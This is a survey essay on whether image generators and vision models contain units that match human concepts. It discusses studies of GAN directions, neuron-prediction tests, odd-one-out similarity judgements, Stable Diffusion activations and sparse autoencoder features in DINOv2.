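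To change someone's hair from brown to blond, the researchers swap one block for another and run the generator on the rebuilt text vectors. The hair changed correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, including scenes in which the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too, and the researchers concede that hair colour may be an easy case. Because the swap happens before the image network runs, it tests how cleanly the text encoder separates the concepts.

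### Does obeying a word require a unit for it?

A generator that draws light from the left when asked doesn't necessarily have a unit for light from the left. Park's networks illustrate this. For one of them, the researchers removed "red" from every training prompt for a red triangle. That network will presumably still draw a red triangle when asked for one, and so appear to follow both words. Only a request for a blue triangle reveals that it can't treat a triangle's colour separately from its shape.

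If a generator instead handles new combinations well, something in the system separates the concepts. That could be the text encoder, as in El Harzli's experiment, or a caption so detailed that little is left to vary, so the image network itself might still have no unit for "light from the left".

A model's failure to follow a prompt also doesn't prove that it lacks a separate unit for the concept. The model that failed to draw women with hats on request could draw them after an intervention. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes a similarly unclear case, using a method that edits photographs by changing their prompts. With one description of a photograph, "aged" made the person look older but "old" didn't. With another description, only "old" worked. The generator may have no general representation of age, or it may have one that neither word activates reliably. Editing the prompt can't show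 which explanation is correct.

The same tests found that changing one attribute often changed others, and that asking for more of an attribute didn't reliably produce a larger change in the picture. If the model represented age as a single direction, someone who could move the activations along it could easily change age gradually. The failure with prompts may only mean that words are an imprecise way to move the activations.

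## Whether the units match human categories

Suppose a researcher finds a single direction that makes the people in generated pictures look older. It would be natural to call it "age" and to conclude that the generator sorts people by age much as we do. That conclusion combines four claims:

1. People can name the unit after seeing the pictures that activate it or the changes it makes.
2. Different people give it the same name.
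3. The name predicts when the unit is active, including in pictures that nobody used to choose the name.
4. The units together divide the visual world as people do.

The first two claims can be true even when the unit's name is wrong. If a unit responds to wrinkles, and the pictures that activate it most all show elderly faces, people will probably call it "age", but that name is wrong if the unit also responds to crumpled linen. The first three claims can also be true while the fourth is false. A network might have an accurate unit for each of 100 breeds of dog and 100 kinds of flower without representing dogs as more similar to fish than to flowers.

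### Letting people choose the words

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) let people describe a generator's directions in their own words. They used BigGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A random change to its input vector usually changes many things in the image at once, so they searched for directions that left the activations at a chosen layer almost unchanged. They found 1,280 and applied each to images of cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

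Paid workers saw a picture before and after the change and described the difference in a sentence or two. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, about half of which occurred more than once. Of the most frequent terms, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects, and 20% described geometry, such as the viewing angle.

Most descriptions mentioned several changes, such as added snow and a darker sky. To get one direction per word, the researchers assumed that directions add up:

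$$d(\text{tall red building}) \approx d(\text{tall}) + d(\text{red}) + d(\text{building})$$

They then calculated the word directions that best fitted all the descriptions together. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since red hair and red brick are different reds.

In a test of the results, people saw a new picture and four altered versions of it, and had to pick the version that used the direction for a given word, such as "snow". Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

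| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New picture of the same kind of scene | 66% |
| New picture of a different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two words combined | 44% |

For the most frequent words, people recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry 47%. In kitchen scenes, everyone recognised "blue", and 93% of answers for "darker" were correct, but only 13% for "angle". So within one kind of scene, the names predict what many of the directions do, especially for colour and light.

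Schwettmann and colleagues write that people still recognised the concept most of the time in other kinds of scene, but the average they report for those scenes is 39%. Some of this drop doesn't reflect a flaw in the directions, because adding kitchen appliances to a lake makes no sense. Some of it comes from people using one word for changes that may need two directions in the GAN. Making a kitchen brighter may mean adding lamps, while making a cottage brighter probably means strengthening the sun.

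The evidence that different people give the same direction the same name is weaker. Ten people each described 600 of the directions, and a language model scored how similar their descriptions were in meaning. Low scores are unsurprising, since free descriptions vary even when people notice the same thing, but directions chosen to be easy to recognise scored barely higher than random ones (0.393 on average, compared with 0.375).

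### Predicting what activates a unit

People can also show that they understand a unit without naming it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs activates it more. They tested 767 neurons in nine networks used as image classifiers and collected more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed the quality checks.

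People were right about 80% of the time when they had photographs as examples, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time. Synthesised pictures, like those researchers used to study curve detectors, helped less.

The two new photographs were the easiest pair to tell apart, because they came from the top and bottom of the neuron's activation range. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesised examples it was close to guessing. People often did badly on neurons they had understood well in the easier test. A name based on the strongest activations may therefore describe only a tiny share of what a neuron does, as with the curve detector whose weak activations were a mixture.

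Larger networks were no easier to understand. The nine networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from about one million pictures to 400 million. The newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). All nine are small by current standards, and none is a generator. The results look much less encouraging than Cammarata's neuron audit, but that audit relied on researchers' judgement of whether a neuron was readable.

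Experiments with people are expensive, so *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a program that picks whichever new photograph looks more like the examples. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's, but only for neurons in early layers (up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The team then scored units by the visual similarity of the five pictures that activate each one most strongly. In a small classifier, directions scored better than single neurons. This gives some support for using directions, but the score rewards visual resemblance. A unit that detected animals perfectly would score badly because animals such as fish and horses look so different.

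Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested how well sparse autoencoder features match attributes that people had marked in bird photographs, such as a striped belly. They trained the autoencoders on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision model that learns from pictures without labels or captions. They used the Dice coefficient to measure the overlap between the photographs that activate a feature and those that people labelled with an attribute.

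Groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature. Even the groups scored well below a linear probe, so the autoencoder didn't isolate all the information the activations contained about the attributes.

A feature may match the label "striped belly" only because species with striped bellies also share a beak shape or a habitat. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using the image generator FLUX.2 to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and removing failed edits by hand. After that edit, a feature matched to "spotted" should switch on and one matched to "solid" should switch off. For one common type of autoencoder, larger lists of features matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. The extra features were apparently better at detecting things that merely occur alongside the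 attribute.

The researchers also scored an autoencoder with random weights using some popular interpretability metrics. It scored about the same as the trained autoencoders on one metric and higher on another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 study by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, found that the standard metrics for vision models don't correlate with one another. A high interpretability score therefore means little unless it is clear what was measured.

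### Sorting things as people do

The fourth claim needs a test of many concepts at once. In the usual test, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an advantage of this task is that people don't need to interpret a rating scale in the same way or be conscious of how similar two things seem.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million of these choices, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. They got comparable choices from the image classifier VGG-16 by multiplying its activations for each pair of pictures:

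$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation for picture $i$. The pair with the largest $S$ belongs together, and the third picture is the odd one out. Suppose $S$ is 7 for a parrot and a cage, 6 for a parrot and a dog, and 3 for a dog and a cage. The network's odd one out is then the dog, but many people would choose the cage.

The researchers then looked for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that would explain the choices. They found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Twelve people gave the network's dimensions labels such as "round", "green" and "food-related". When a GAN generated pictures to score as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures seemed to fit the dimension's label.

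People could name many of the network's dimensions, and the usual checks supported the names. But the dimensions only partly matched human ones. On the network's animal dimension, some pictures of animals scored very low, while cages and mesh scored high. Its string dimension included things that aren't string-like, perhaps because they are thin and curvy. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, but the overall correlation between the network's similarities and the human ones was 0.55.

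The human dimensions were mostly about what things are, while VGG-16's were mostly about how they look or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP. People and VGG-16 also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't prove that they use the same categories.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) identified where vision models disagree with people by collecting new human choices at three levels of abstraction and comparing them with the choices of several models. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

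| What the three pictures compare | Ordinary models | After extra training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, such as animals and plants | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| One class against another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were good at distinguishing classes, which many of them had been trained to do, and worst at broad categories. One classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A network can therefore have excellent units for lizards and for leaves and still lack the category "animal".

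The researchers first adjusted a model to fit human choices, then used its artificial odd-one-out answers for the extra training. This training moved the lizards towards other animals. The retrained models even scored above the level of agreement among people. This is possible because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often chose differently. These networks can evidently learn human categories, but their original training did little to produce them.

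### The same test inside Stable Diffusion

Almost none of this evidence on sorting comes from generators. The main exception is *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, in which Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out test to three versions of Stable Diffusion. They added noise to photographs, ran one denoising step, averaged each U-Net block's activations over all positions, and compared the averages.

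With an empty prompt, the best block in each version agreed with people 43% to 45% of the time. The highest possible score is about 67%, because people disagree with one another. Vision models trained on far fewer pictures score similarly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is within the human range for shape preference, so a network can resemble people on that test without sorting objects as they do.

The method may partly explain the low score. Averaging over positions discards the layout, and the similarity formula counts every large difference between activations, whether or not it matters to people. Linhardt and colleagues learned a linear transformation that brought the activations considerably closer to human choices, but they still matched those choices less well than models trained to match pictures with text.

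The researchers also tried to predict 45 human dimensions from the activations. Red, green and yellow were easiest to predict from the shallower blocks, while most other concepts were easiest to predict from the same block in the enlarging half of the U-Net. This only weakly supports the idea that different layers handle different concepts.

Adding the prompt "a photo of a", followed by the object's name, kept the match between a generator's activations and human categories steady even when noise hid most of the picture. At that noise level, the network depends almost entirely on the text, so such a match may come from the words in the prompt. A fair test of the image network should leave out the object's name.

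### Units with no everyday name

A unit can also be useful to a network without matching any ordinary word. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2. They ranked the features by how much each contributed to naming objects, outlining them or estimating depth before looking at what the features responded to.

Some of the features that mattered most for identifying an object were active everywhere except on it. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts. One was active all around a rabbit but not on it, and it switched off when they covered the rabbit, so it depended on the rabbit being there. Someone who saw only the areas where it was active might have named it "grass". The painters' term "negative space", meaning the area around a subject, is similar, but it applies whatever the subject is.

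To study depth, the researchers altered photographs to remove some clues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows. The 100 most relevant features fell into three main groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to changes in fine texture. Vision scientists would recognise all three as clues to distance, though some features responded to several of them. The shadow feature helps to estimate depth, although most people think of shadows as part of the lighting, so a unit may have an accurate name and still belong to an unexpected group.

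Hundreds of other features were active only on "register" tokens, which don't correspond to any patch of the picture. These features responded to properties of the whole scene, such as illumination, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. These properties are an odd group in everyday terms, but none of them has a position in the picture. Three more features were active in every picture and indicated only whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

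DINOv2 doesn't generate pictures, so these features may not exist in Stable Diffusion. Conceptor's link between sweet peppers and fingers suggests that generators also group things in ways that people understand but have no word for. Such a unit can still be interpretable, since a short phrase may be enough to describe it, but it is easy to miss in a search that starts from a vocabulary.

### Concepts that generators leave out or exaggerate

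Another way to compare generators with people's world is to count what appears in their pictures. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large public collection that developers used to train generators. They gave the captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Then they ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. In essence, the score for each feature is

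$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{generated}}}{p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{generated}}}$$

where each $p$ measures how prevalent the concept is. A score of 0.5 means that it is equally prevalent in both sets. If it is nine times as prevalent in the real pictures, the score is 0.1, and anything lower counts as a blind spot. Above 0.9, the concept counts as exaggerated.

The missing concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the plain white areas of documents. Palm trees, wooden backgrounds and shadows under animals were too common, and all four generators tended to draw these shadows as almost solid black. Some gaps were specific to one model, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw a pan. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles (a correlation of 0.82), while version 1.5 had much less in common with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended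 to have the largest mismatches.

The dark shadows add to the earlier findings on lighting, because a shadow can point in the right direction and still be too strong. But this study measures only the generators' output, using another model, DINOv2. A generator may have a unit for bird feeders that ordinary captions don't activate, just as the half-trained networks could draw women with hats only after an intervention. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method misses any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. DINOv2 could also respond differently to a real bird feeder and a recognisable generated one.

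### Do the names come from the network or the researchers?

People mostly find units for things they have thought of looking for. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes steering image generation with features such as "elderly", "sunglasses" and "anime". The researchers kept only the roughly 10% of features that were active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, so their success with those features does not show whether the other 90% match human categories.

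Starting from a named concept, as Baker does, is a good way to test whether that concept has features, but it won't find a feature such as "everywhere except the rabbit". Fixed vocabularies have the same limitation. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) reports a study with 32 people that included features named from a standard list of visual concepts. GAN Dissection's overlap score could find only objects that its labelling network could label.

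Researchers can reduce this bias by ranking features by their usefulness, as Fel, Wang and colleagues did, or by asking people to describe whatever changes. Both methods still produced many ordinary names, so a biased search can't account for all of them. Asking for descriptions still leaves some bias, because no direction for shadows will appear in the vocabulary if nobody mentions that the shadows have moved.

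A second worry is that language models now write many of the labels. A fluent label can be wrong, and a person who sees it next to a few well-chosen pictures may accept it. Chiaburu and colleagues check the labels of features in vision models by using them to make predictions:

1. A captioning model describes each patch of a picture in words.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five pictures that activate the feature strongly, and guesses what the feature represents.
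3. A language model then receives this label and the captions of ten other pictures, five of which activate the feature strongly. It predicts the activation at each patch.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The method uses language models to name each feature from image captions, then tests whether the name predicts the feature's activity. The researchers also checked it in a study with people. The language models never see the pictures, so if the captions don't mention where the light comes from, a perfect feature for "lit from the left" will get a poor label and a low score. Klotz and colleagues avoid this problem by using labels from people, but they can test only the attributes on the annotators' list.

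The remaining objection is that networks trained with text may get human categories from the text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose features researchers can name by finding the words that activate them most. One feature, "British", responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so it could easily pick up such a category from the captions. Stable Diffusion could get human categories in the same way through its CLIP text encoder.

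Networks that never see text provide a partial answer. Fel, Wang and colleagues found recognisable features for objects, edges and shadows in DINOv2. Jensen (2026) found about 12,000 directions in its successor, DINOv3, and describes them in *Playing with Vision Embeddings* as "usually-interpretable", though that is one person's impression. Among generators, BigGAN provides the best evidence. Its developers gave it scene categories but no captions, and people could still recognise its directions for "blue" and "darker". Human habits shaped its training, because people chose the categories and took the photographs, but it didn't learn those two directions from descriptions of pictures.
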